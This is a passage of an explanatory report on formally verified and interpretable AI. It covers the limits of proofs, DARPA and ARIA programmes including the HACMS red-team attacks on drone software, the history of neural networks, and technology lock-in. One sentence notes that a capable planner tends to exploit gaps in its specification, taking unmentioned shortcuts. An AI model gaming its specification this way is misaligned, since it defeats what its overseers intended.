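In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't give strong guarantees about physical events. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of how it affects the human body, and nobody has one. He also thinks that the most serious threats from AI are among the hardest to model.

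*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already addresses part of this. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI works. The model can also deliberately overestimate the danger, as the 7-metre rule does. Engineers already design bridges for heavier loads than they expect, so they don't have to predict every lorry.

This reply works for bridges and warehouse robots because a few quantities determine whether they are safe. It's much weaker for a chatbot that talks to millions of people. The framework requires the world model to include every effect that matters for the specification, and for a chatbot those effects include what its users do with the answers. A narrower specification, such as "never print a DNA sequence from this list of known pathogens", would be easier to prove, but a system that satisfied it could still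 help someone design a pathogen that isn't on the list.

A proven limit on the probability of harm still depends on the world model being right. If the verifier shows that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, the real limit is only about 1%.

Another reply is to let the model improve during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model people can analyse, and that detect and correct departures from the specification. The warehouse robot could slow down whenever it sees someone moving faster than its model allows. This would help with errors that show up before they do harm, but not with the DNA sequence, where the first sign of an error could be an outbreak. The proposal is still a research plan, with early results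 on parts of it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's point about intelligence holds for the proofs, but a capable system could still look for gaps in the specification. A planner that maximises a goal tends to find these gaps even without intending to cheat, because its search does not distinguish between a forbidden shortcut and one that is merely unmentioned.

### Where checked generation already competes

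In contest mathematics, checked provers now match the best unchecked language models.

In research mathematics, models can still tackle more problems without formal checking, but their results are less useful until somebody checks them. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It first thought its proof for one problem was probably right, but changed its mind after experts examined it. For results that Lean can express, checking no longer takes long. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formalising and verifying the solution therefore added about a fifth to the time, though OpenAI used thousands of agents, and fields with few definitions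 in Lean would need more preparation.

For small pieces of critical software, proof already beats testing. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to eleven compilers, which translate source code into machine code. They reported more than 325 new bugs, but found none in the verified core of CompCert, a compiler that people had proved correct. This shows the value of verified software, but not yet of AI-generated proofs at that scale. For most everyday software, unchecked generation is well ahead, because users rarely write down exactly what they want, which a proof requires.

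Checked generation doesn't compete on tasks for which nobody can write a specification, such as recognising a face, summarising a letter or advising a patient. A hospital could still use it for the parts of patient advice that can be specified. For example, a language model might draft the advice while a verified program makes sure that no prescription exceeds the maximum dose for the patient's weight.

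## What have government programmes for explainable and assured AI achieved?

The US and UK governments have paid for research into AI that people can understand or check, mostly through DARPA and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The clearest success is a helicopter whose software professional hackers failed to break, but the verified parts of that software used no machine learning. The programmes for machine learning systems have mostly produced papers and tools so far.

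| Programme | Years | What the agency wanted | How it tests the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | 2012–2017 | Vehicle software without the bugs hackers exploit | Professional hackers attack the vehicles |
| Explainable AI, or XAI (DARPA) | 2017–2021 | AI that its users can understand, trust and manage | Studies with users |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | 2018 to about 2022 | Safety guarantees for machines that learn | Simulators and experimental vehicles |
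| ANSR (DARPA) | From 2023 | Trustworthy systems that combine learning and symbolic reasoning | Planned: surveying a city autonomously |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024–2027 | At first, AI that acts only within mathematical guarantees | Since 2026, hackers attack verified software |
| Penn State project (US Department of Energy) | From 2026 | Factory AI that explains its advice | Trials with two manufacturers |

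### Hackers against a verified helicopter

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from the perspective of its managers. DARPA first gave a team of professional hackers, the Red Team, six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The Red Team found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to a small drone in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

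Researchers then rewrote most of the drone's software, partly in a new programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the drone drops any message without the right credentials or format, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. An attacker could still block messages by jamming the radio. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and lacked a few of the old version's functions, including about a fifth of its GPS navigation. The Red Team had another six weeks to attack it and could not break in.

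Manufacturers can rarely rewrite all their software, so in the second round the researchers left a camera program running on ordinary Linux. They used seL4, the verified kernel, to separate the Linux part from the flight software, then gave the Red Team full control of it. The Red Team destroyed the camera program while the drone was flying but couldn't affect anything else. Boeing's engineers set up the Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, in the same way. Two test pilots were on board during the last attack and noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

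The Red Team worked for DARPA, could not touch the vehicles, and had to assume the hardware was correct. The closest thing to an outside test came in 2021, when DARPA invited anyone at the hacking convention DEF CON to try. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody succeeded.

Verified software ran only slightly slower than unverified software. For example, the verified kernel seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. Fisher and colleagues say that verified code is usually a bit slower because each shortcut that speeds up a program needs its own proof.

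It is harder to tell how widely people use the results. In the programme's last phase, researchers studied how the methods could help ground robots, military trucks, ship controls, weapons and satellites, but only some of these studies produced a working demonstration. DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that parts of government and industry have adopted them, but it gives no numbers.

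Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs. Congress instead told the Pentagon to study such methods, in a clause that Fisher credits to HACMS in *Formal Methods at Scale*. In December 2023, DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme judged ten years on, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4.

One obstacle to wider use was a shortage of people who could write the proofs. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Facebook avoided the problem with Infer, a much weaker tool that proves only that two kinds of bug are absent and checks each change to the company's code in under ten minutes.

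### Explaining black boxes to their users

DARPA's XAI programme was the largest test of whether explanations help people use AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list three things it needed: more explainable models, better ways to present explanations, and an understanding of the psychology involved. In a 2017 presentation, Gunning listed the questions a user should be able to answer, such as when the system fails and how to correct an error.

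Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University ran one of the programme's user studies, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They showed 124 people an AI playing a simple strategy game. One group got no explanation, a second saw heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the AI, a third saw bars showing the AI's predicted reward for each move, and a fourth saw both.

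Only the people who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. But they found the task much more mentally demanding, and in some situations they predicted the AI's next move worst of the four groups. Explanations can therefore help people understand a system without making them better at using it, much as in the apartment-price experiments.

Results from real jobs are less encouraging. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes two projects with experts, one on detecting fraud in online shopping and the other on matching papers with reviewers. Popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance in either project.

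The company Kitware collected code and papers from the XAI programme's research teams in a public toolkit called XAITK, which includes a package for making heat maps of images. The toolkit is useful to researchers, but it isn't evidence that soldiers or intelligence analysts now make better decisions.

### Was Rudin right about the programme?

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals listed three approaches: making deep networks explain themselves, building interpretable models, and fitting a simpler model to a black box. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas took the second approach, working on models made of probabilities and logical rules. The call was therefore broader than Rudin implies when she complains that DARPA paid people to explain black boxes when it could have funded models that need no explanation.

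Her criticism of DARPA's assumptions is more persuasive. Gunning's chart showed readable models among the least accurate before anyone had tested them on the programme's tasks. The programme also asked teams to build an interface to present explanations, which a points score doesn't need.

However, DARPA wanted systems that find events in images and video or control autonomous vehicles, while Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data. In 2016, no interpretable image model came close to a deep network's accuracy. Rudin's group published ProtoPNet, an interpretable image model, two years later. With DARPA's money, someone might have built such a model sooner and improved it further by 2021.

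We can't tell from the programme whether that would have happened, because DARPA did not design it to compare the two kinds of model. To do so, it would have had to give two teams the same task and budget, with one explaining a black box and the other building a readable replacement, and then compare how well people worked with each.

### Guarantees for machines that learn

HACMS showed that engineers could prove useful properties of conventional vehicle software. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme attempted something similar for vehicles that contain neural networks. DARPA (2020) explains that machine learning is unpredictable and lacks the mathematics needed to guarantee that it behaves correctly. The programme therefore aimed for what it called continual assurance, in which engineers establish provisional guarantees at design time and software keeps checking them while the vehicle operates.

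In one project, an experimental Boeing aircraft used a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. Daniel Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the network fail, and found some in which the simulated aircraft left the runway. They worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures.

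This systematic testing made the aircraft safer but was not a proof, whereas the HACMS researchers had proved that their drone would reject every badly formed message.

The briefing charts *Assured Autonomy* list a toolbox, a planned release on a Pentagon platform, workshops, publications and a competition for verifying neural networks. Researchers still run a competition of that kind every year, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck competed in it in 2026. So the programme helped to build a research community, but the charts list no vehicle in regular service.

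### Funding for neurosymbolic systems

DARPA's next attempt was Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which funds combinations of data-driven and symbolic systems. DARPA (2022) argued that purely data-driven systems are opaque and need unsustainable amounts of data and computation, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The planned test is an autonomous system that surveys a busy city and distinguishes between friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles.

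DARPA announced in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) that it had chosen the ANSR teams. ANSR has had no known public test as demanding as the HACMS attacks, so it is too early to say whether its systems work better than end-to-end networks. The Tufts robot's win at the Tower of Hanoi suggests they could work better when the rules are fixed, but a city's rules are much harder to write down.

The newest award went to a manufacturing project. In November 2026, Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* described the project, which is funded by the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI. The team is training neural networks to spot defects in photographs of welds and building a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts written by experts. If a network detects tiny holes in a weld, the system follows the links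 to a likely cause, such as a welder moving too fast, and suggests a change for a person to check.

An engineer could read and correct every link in that graph, but the network that detects the holes would still be a black box. If it mistakes a shadow for a hole, the graph would supply a sensible explanation for a defect that isn't there. The second trial, with General Motors, is about rebalancing an assembly line. The researchers say that a system that works for both a small and a large manufacturer should work for firms of every size, but two companies are weak evidence for that.

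The project has no results yet. The team plans to measure a factory's energy use before and after it installs the tools, to see whether they save energy.

### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that lets a powerful AI act only when a proof shows that its actions meet a specification. One group would build the mathematical tools, a non-profit organisation would get £18 million to train AI to use them, and other teams would test the results on problems such as energy grids and clinical trials.

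ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the skills ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

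ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of trials on physical systems, which were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had wrongly assumed that developers might not make risky AI openly available. Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that governments have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director.

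The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Teams work in eight-week cycles, using AI to write critical software and proofs that it is secure, and a central Red Team attacks each system. This approach is very close to that of HACMS, but with AI doing much of the proof work. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In December 2026, ARIA's funding page still listed the winners of the first cybersecurity call as unannounced.

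The change makes the programme's goal easier to reach, because specifying what a firewall must block is much simpler than specifying what an AI may do to a power grid. It also makes the programme more dependent on black boxes, because ARIA is counting on private companies' language models to find the proofs, and its own tools only check them.

One team from the original trials interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The team is now working with companies to build and test a guaranteed system based on this groundwork.

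### Public and private money

These programmes were small by the standards of the AI industry. SRI, a research institute, lists $5.4 million for its work on ANSR and $2.02 million for its work on Assured Autonomy. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

In 2018, DARPA committed $2 billion to a campaign called AI Next, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). The campaign covered many kinds of AI research, so only part of the money went to explanation and assurance. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that private investment in AI companies was about $93.5 billion in 2021, the year XAI ended. The whole AI Next commitment was about 2% of that amount.

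ARIA's £59 million is about $75 million, or $21 million a year over three and a half years. According to the AI Index, private AI investment in 2024 was $4.5 billion in the UK, roughly 200 times that yearly amount, and $109 billion in the US, roughly 5,000 times.

These comparisons are rough because the AI Index counts money that investors put into companies. That leaves out what Google and Microsoft spend on their own research, but includes money for sales, offices and AI products that don't use deep learning. Private companies have also paid for some of the most transparent systems, including Microsoft's EBM, OpenAI's weight-sparse networks and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

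Public funding achieved the most where someone could write down what the system had to do. In HACMS, a few research groups took less than five years to turn a drone that hackers could take control of into one they couldn't break into. None of these programmes trained an interpretable language model, so their results don't show what one would achieve with a large budget.

A government could test that fairly cheaply. Steerling still lacks an ordinary model of the same size to compare it with. Training one with the same number of operations would take about 53,000 hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $160,000, not counting salaries and failed runs. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $21 million, so training two models at that scale, one with the concept layer and one without, would use about two years of Safeguarded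 AI's budget.

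## Does the return of neural networks show that neglected approaches can win?

Most researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the 1990s, but after 2012 neural networks became the main approach in most of AI. Supporters of readable and symbolic systems sometimes cite this history to argue that experts could be just as wrong about the approaches they neglect today. Whether the argument works depends on why neural networks failed earlier and what changed.

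### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had a grid of 400 light sensors and 512 detectors, each wired to at most 40 sensors. Each of its eight output units multiplied the detectors' signals by adjustable weights, added up the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. After a mistake, the machine changed the weights of the active detectors. Rosenblatt's group proved that if some setting of the weights sorted all the examples correctly, this rule would find such a setting in a finite number of steps.

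A navy press release in 1958 led to headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". The publicity annoyed researchers in symbolic AI, who programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which is based partly on interviews with the people involved, describes public quarrels between Rosenblatt and Marvin Minsky of MIT. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert decided to work out exactly what perceptrons could not do. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the project and that they thought neural networks were wasting research money.

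### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied "the simplest learning machines", which have only one layer of adjustable weights. The detectors feeding that layer could compute anything, but each could look at only part of the retina, since otherwise one detector could do the whole task. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, they explain that they first limited the diameter of each detector's view, then found it more interesting to limit the number of points it could see.

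They proved that a perceptron can compute parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, only if at least one of its detectors looks at the whole retina. To tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, a perceptron needs detectors that look at more points as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some must look at many hundreds. If each detector can look only at a region of limited diameter, no perceptron can recognise connectedness on a large enough retina.

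The last proof is short. Draw three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, join the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. Make the bars so long that no detector can see both ends. Let s be the perceptron's total for the first figure below, a the change in the total when the left join moves, and b the change when the right join moves:

| Left end joins the middle bar to | Right end joins the middle bar to | In one piece? | Total |
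|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No | s |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | s + a |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | s + b |
| Bottom | Bottom | No | s + a + b |

Suppose the perceptron answers "yes" when the total is above zero. Then s must be zero or less, while s + a and s + b must both be positive. So b is positive, which makes s + a + b positive too, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as being in one piece.

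These theorems don't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For example, one extra node is enough to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The node switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from a total that would otherwise be 2. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable way to train the earlier layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to multilayer networks "is sterile".

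### Why the money ran out

Most of the decline in neural network research came before the book, although many people read it as proof that neural networks in general were hopeless, and it is often blamed for ending their funding. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to other work by the mid-1960s because, as he told Olazaran, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money at about the same time and switched to symbolic AI.

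Rosenblatt carried on, but the navy's grants were around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Marvin Denicoff of the navy's research office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the sweeping interpretation of *Perceptrons* came from the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their claim to money and authority. This helps explain why a guess about multilayer networks was treated like a theorem. It doesn't explain why Widrow's group got stuck, since its members believed in neural networks and were motivated to succeed.

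Papert, for his part, compares the standard history to a fairy tale about two sister sciences in *One AI or Many?*, his 1988 essay.

Symbolic AI also went through periods of lost funding and confidence, known as AI winters. A critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 contributed to cuts in Britain, and DARPA cut its support for robotics in the same decade. Another winter followed in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. By then, neural networks were popular again.

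### Backpropagation

A few researchers kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, mainly in Europe, the US and Japan. Paul Werbos had already developed a form of backpropagation, a method for training several layers at once that later helped revive the field. Olazaran reports that Werbos met resistance to the idea of using it in neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986.

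Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose an output is 0.2 too high, the loss is half the squared error, and a node in the previous layer feeds into the output through a weight of 0.5. A small increase in that node's value raises the loss by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 times the increase. The program multiplies this 0.1 by how strongly each earlier weight affects the node, and repeats the process back through the layers. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The method fails with Rosenblatt's on-off thresholds, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change their output, so Rumelhart and his colleagues used a smooth curve instead.

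Minsky and Papert were not persuaded. Rumelhart's network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn the parity of four bits, and in 1988 they asked whether that was a good result or a bad one. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that by the late 1980s a million was acceptable.

Other researchers were more impressed by systems such as NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text in about 12 hours of computing. DECtalk, a commercial rule-based program, was better but had taken many years to develop. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

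### The second decline

In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training an SVM has a single best solution that the program can find, while a neural network can settle on different solutions depending on its starting weights. SVMs were therefore better understood, and often at least as accurate on the small datasets of the time. In a 1998 comparison by Yann LeCun and colleagues, the best single neural network and the best SVM each misread 0.8% of handwritten digits.

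Small groups again kept neural networks going, including LeCun's in the US and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had helped Hinton move to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it started a small programme, led by him, that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme paid largely for meetings and modest research support. In 2007 the organisers of the field's main conference turned down a workshop on deep learning, so the group held its own nearby.

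### The 2012 result

ImageNet's annual competition asked programs to name the main object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. In 2012 the entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton was wrong on 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by people. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters. The winning entry averaged seven such networks, two of which were trained on extra pictures, but a single network without the extra pictures had an error of 18.2% and would also have won.

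The best comparison for separating new ideas from new resources is the network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes:

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | Krizhevsky's network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Main design | Small pattern detectors, reused across the picture | The same, with more layers |
| Activation function | Smooth S-shaped curve | ReLU |
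| Parameters | About 10,000 | 60 million |
| Training pictures | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Hardware | A workstation, for three days | Two graphics cards, for five or six days |

The ideas in the first two rows hardly changed. Some newer ideas helped, including ReLU, which made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off random nodes during training so that the network memorises less. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and cut its errors by about 60% using modern techniques, without more data or a larger network. So the newer ideas mattered, but they could not have produced the 2012 result on 1989 hardware.

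Krizhevsky's network used about 0.7 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one picture, and roughly three times as many to train on it. Going through 1.2 million pictures 90 times took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, counting each multiplication and addition separately. A computer doing a million operations a second, a good speed for a laboratory in 1986, would have needed 14,000 years. A 2005 desktop doing five billion a second would have needed about three years. A reader commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that making neural networks work 20 years early would probably have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon.

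Neglect probably delayed the ideas behind neural networks. Papert wrote in 1988 that the new demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease" (quoted in Olazaran). More funding might therefore have produced postcode readers several years earlier. It would have done much less to speed up the ImageNet result, which also needed cheap graphics chips and a million labelled photographs.

### How far the precedent reaches

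The history does show that expert opinion can be wrong for a long time. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines they analysed, and a reasonable person in 1969 could have shared their doubts about larger ones. The mistake was to treat a method's poor results at a small scale as its limit. Continuing the research also cost little compared with what it eventually made possible, and it had unexpected uses. For example, telephone modems use Widrow's training rule for single-layer networks to correct for distortion on the line.

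But people tell this story because neural networks won. Suppose researchers have abandoned 40 approaches since 1950 and two have come back. The history of either would sound as encouraging as this one, although only one approach in twenty returned. Analogue computers lost to digital ones at about the time the perceptron fell out of favour, and they have not regained their position. Even within neural networks, most of the old ideas stayed on the margins. Researchers could train hidden layers in the Boltzmann machine, a network with randomly switching nodes, a year before backpropagation became famous, but few developers use it today.

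A one-in-twenty chance that readable models will catch up can justify a small grant, but it is too low to justify predicting that they will or making a plan that depends on it.

Neural networks also benefited more than most methods from cheaper computing. By contrast, with 50 possible operations at each step, a thousand times as much compute lets an exhaustive program search cover programs fewer than two steps longer. The SVMs that neural networks displaced scaled poorly with data. Training time for the standard kind grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so 20 times as many pictures take at least 400 times as long. Today's neglected approaches have to compete with neural networks, which use extra data and compute very well.

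Symbolic AI is also a poor example of an approach that lacked support. It led the field for about two decades with DARPA funding, and later had large projects such as Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems. This objection doesn't apply to interpretable neural networks, which are mostly recent and have never had comparable funding.

### What a neglected approach would need to show

Around 2005, neural networks already had several advantages that a sceptic could have checked. A neglected approach today would resemble them if:

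- It wins at something useful. In 2003 a neural network at Microsoft misread only 0.4% of the standard handwritten digits, against 0.56% for the best SVM, and banks had been using neural networks to read cheques for years. Language models that write Lean proofs meet this test, but they are no longer neglected.
- Its results improve with more data and compute about as fast as its competitor's. Steerling's small-scale measurements are encouraging, but the full-size comparison is still missing.
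- It runs well on hardware that other people are paying to improve. Video games paid for the graphics chips that neural networks needed. Weight-sparse networks fail this test, because the same chips handle scattered weights badly.
- It can learn a new task from examples, without someone describing the task's structure first. The planner in the Tufts robot needed labelled moves, and most concept bottlenecks need labelled concepts. Steerling automates the labelling.
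- Its main shortage is something money can buy. Neural networks lacked data and compute. A small decision tree that has to compute parity lacks a compact way to express it, and a larger budget won't provide one.

Language models with a concept layer come closest to this description among the approaches that are still neglected, but they have not had a win. There is no public evidence yet that customers would accept Steerling's lower test scores in return for seeing its concepts.

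## Is the remaining gap an intrinsic limit or a result of underinvestment?

Steerling's lower scores could mean that readable language models are inherently weaker, or that too few people have worked on them with too little money. Most other gaps between interpretable models and deep learning could also have either cause. Extra funding won't remove an intrinsic limit, but if the cause is underinvestment, deep learning may be ahead partly because of its head start.

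### How an early lead can become permanent

Economists call it lock-in when a technology stays dominant because of past adoption, even if an alternative could have been as good. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how this can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly. Its model has two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them.

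People adopt one technology each, in random order. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. In the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, takes from Arthur, people get a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each technology's benefit then rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. At first everyone follows their own preference, so the lead changes like a running count of coin tosses. Here is one possible run:

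| Adopters so far | Chose A | Chose B | Benefit of A to someone who prefers B | Benefit of B to the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| 151 | 86 | 65 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

After 151 adopters, A leads by 21, and even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. B could have won in the same way if a few more people who prefer it had arrived early. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 adopters on average for one to lead by 21.

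A subsidy of 0.2 would persuade the 152nd adopter to choose B. After 1,000 adopters, A has 935 users and B has 65, so the subsidy would have to be more than 85. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concludes that small subsidies don't work once a technology has locked in, while large ones can drive out the leader. A government that clearly favours one technology should therefore support it at the start.

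Neither technology is better for everyone in this run, but in another version of the model the better one loses. Everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten users, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten users. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so nobody ever tries B. Yet B would have caught up after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number. People who think that transparent AI is underfunded believe it is in B's position.

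Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B and saw its potential could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Puffert replied that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better, as is true of readable language models. Many readable methods, such as CORELS, are also free, so nobody could recover an early loss by raising the price.

Lock-in is also hard to demonstrate in practice. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that found the rival Dvorak keyboard at most 2% to 6% more efficient. Arthur himself wrote in 1983 that nobody had yet shown that his results applied to the real economy. He also noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off.

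### Chips, software and skills

Hooker (2020) applies a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, until researchers began training them on graphics chips. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

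The lottery had earlier favoured symbolic AI. The main programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, were well suited to logic, while researchers mostly had to write neural networks in lower-level languages.

Today's chips favour models that multiply large blocks of numbers. Hooker's example of a model they don't suit is the capsule network, an image model designed to cope better with rotated objects and with how their parts fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. In 2020, developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers mostly designed chips for models that already had a market.

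Hardware hurts some readable models more than others. Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, and an H100 chip's circuits for solid blocks of numbers are about 16 times faster than its other circuits. If that speed difference were the only hardware penalty, sparse networks would still need 6 to 60 times as much compute on a perfect chip for them. The penalty may be larger, because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

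Hooker thought the next few generations of chips would probably handle sparse networks better. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers should write software for sparse computing before the chips arrive, because this would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

Steerling's concept layer uses the same block multiplications as any transformer, so hardware is a poor explanation for its lower scores. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion models. Steerling is a text diffusion model, but it is also a transformer, so any penalty is probably small.

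Skills can also produce lock-in. Rudin complains that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable machine learning, and that standard toolkits offer little for building readable models. Post-hoc explanation methods have an advantage because most use derivatives, which deep-learning software already calculates. Finding a good readable model often takes a harder search and someone who knows the field.

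### Who profits from a readable model?

Rudin also argues that companies make money from secrecy. A company that charges for each prediction couldn't charge much for a list of three rules, because any court could copy it. She adds that these companies aren't necessarily held responsible for their mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as ideal when other sources rated it as dangerous. Outsiders couldn't find out why, because the model was secret.

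She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. Charities and universities could fund models for courts and hospitals this way.

The incentive argument is convincing for small models that are easy to copy. It is weaker for language models, because a company can keep a readable model secret. For example, Rudin says the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. OpenAI could likewise sell access to a readable language model without releasing the weights, and its engineers could find faults more easily. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain why developers can't read their own language models.

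### The case for an intrinsic limit

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI systems. He says that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He describes the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision, where built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

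The chess example in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is less clear-cut than he suggests, because Deep Blue combined its enormous search with about 8,000 hand-chosen features. His argument is also about built-in knowledge, which is different from readability. GOSDT and RiskSLIM use search and learning, the two methods he recommends, to find models that people can read.

However, Sutton also says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". If he is right, a model that can do most of what a person can do would also be too complex to describe in a short set of rules. Supporters of an intrinsic limit can add that a readable model has to use ideas that people already have. This requirement rules out many possible models, and the harder the task, the more likely it is to rule out the best one.

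### Two expensive symbolic projects

Cyc was the most persistent attempt to write down human knowledge for a computer. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his staff entered facts and rules that most people take for granted, such as that a dropped apple falls. Lenat predicted that Cyc would begin to learn by reading once it had enough of them. According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years and produced 30 million rules, but there is still no evidence that it has general intelligence.

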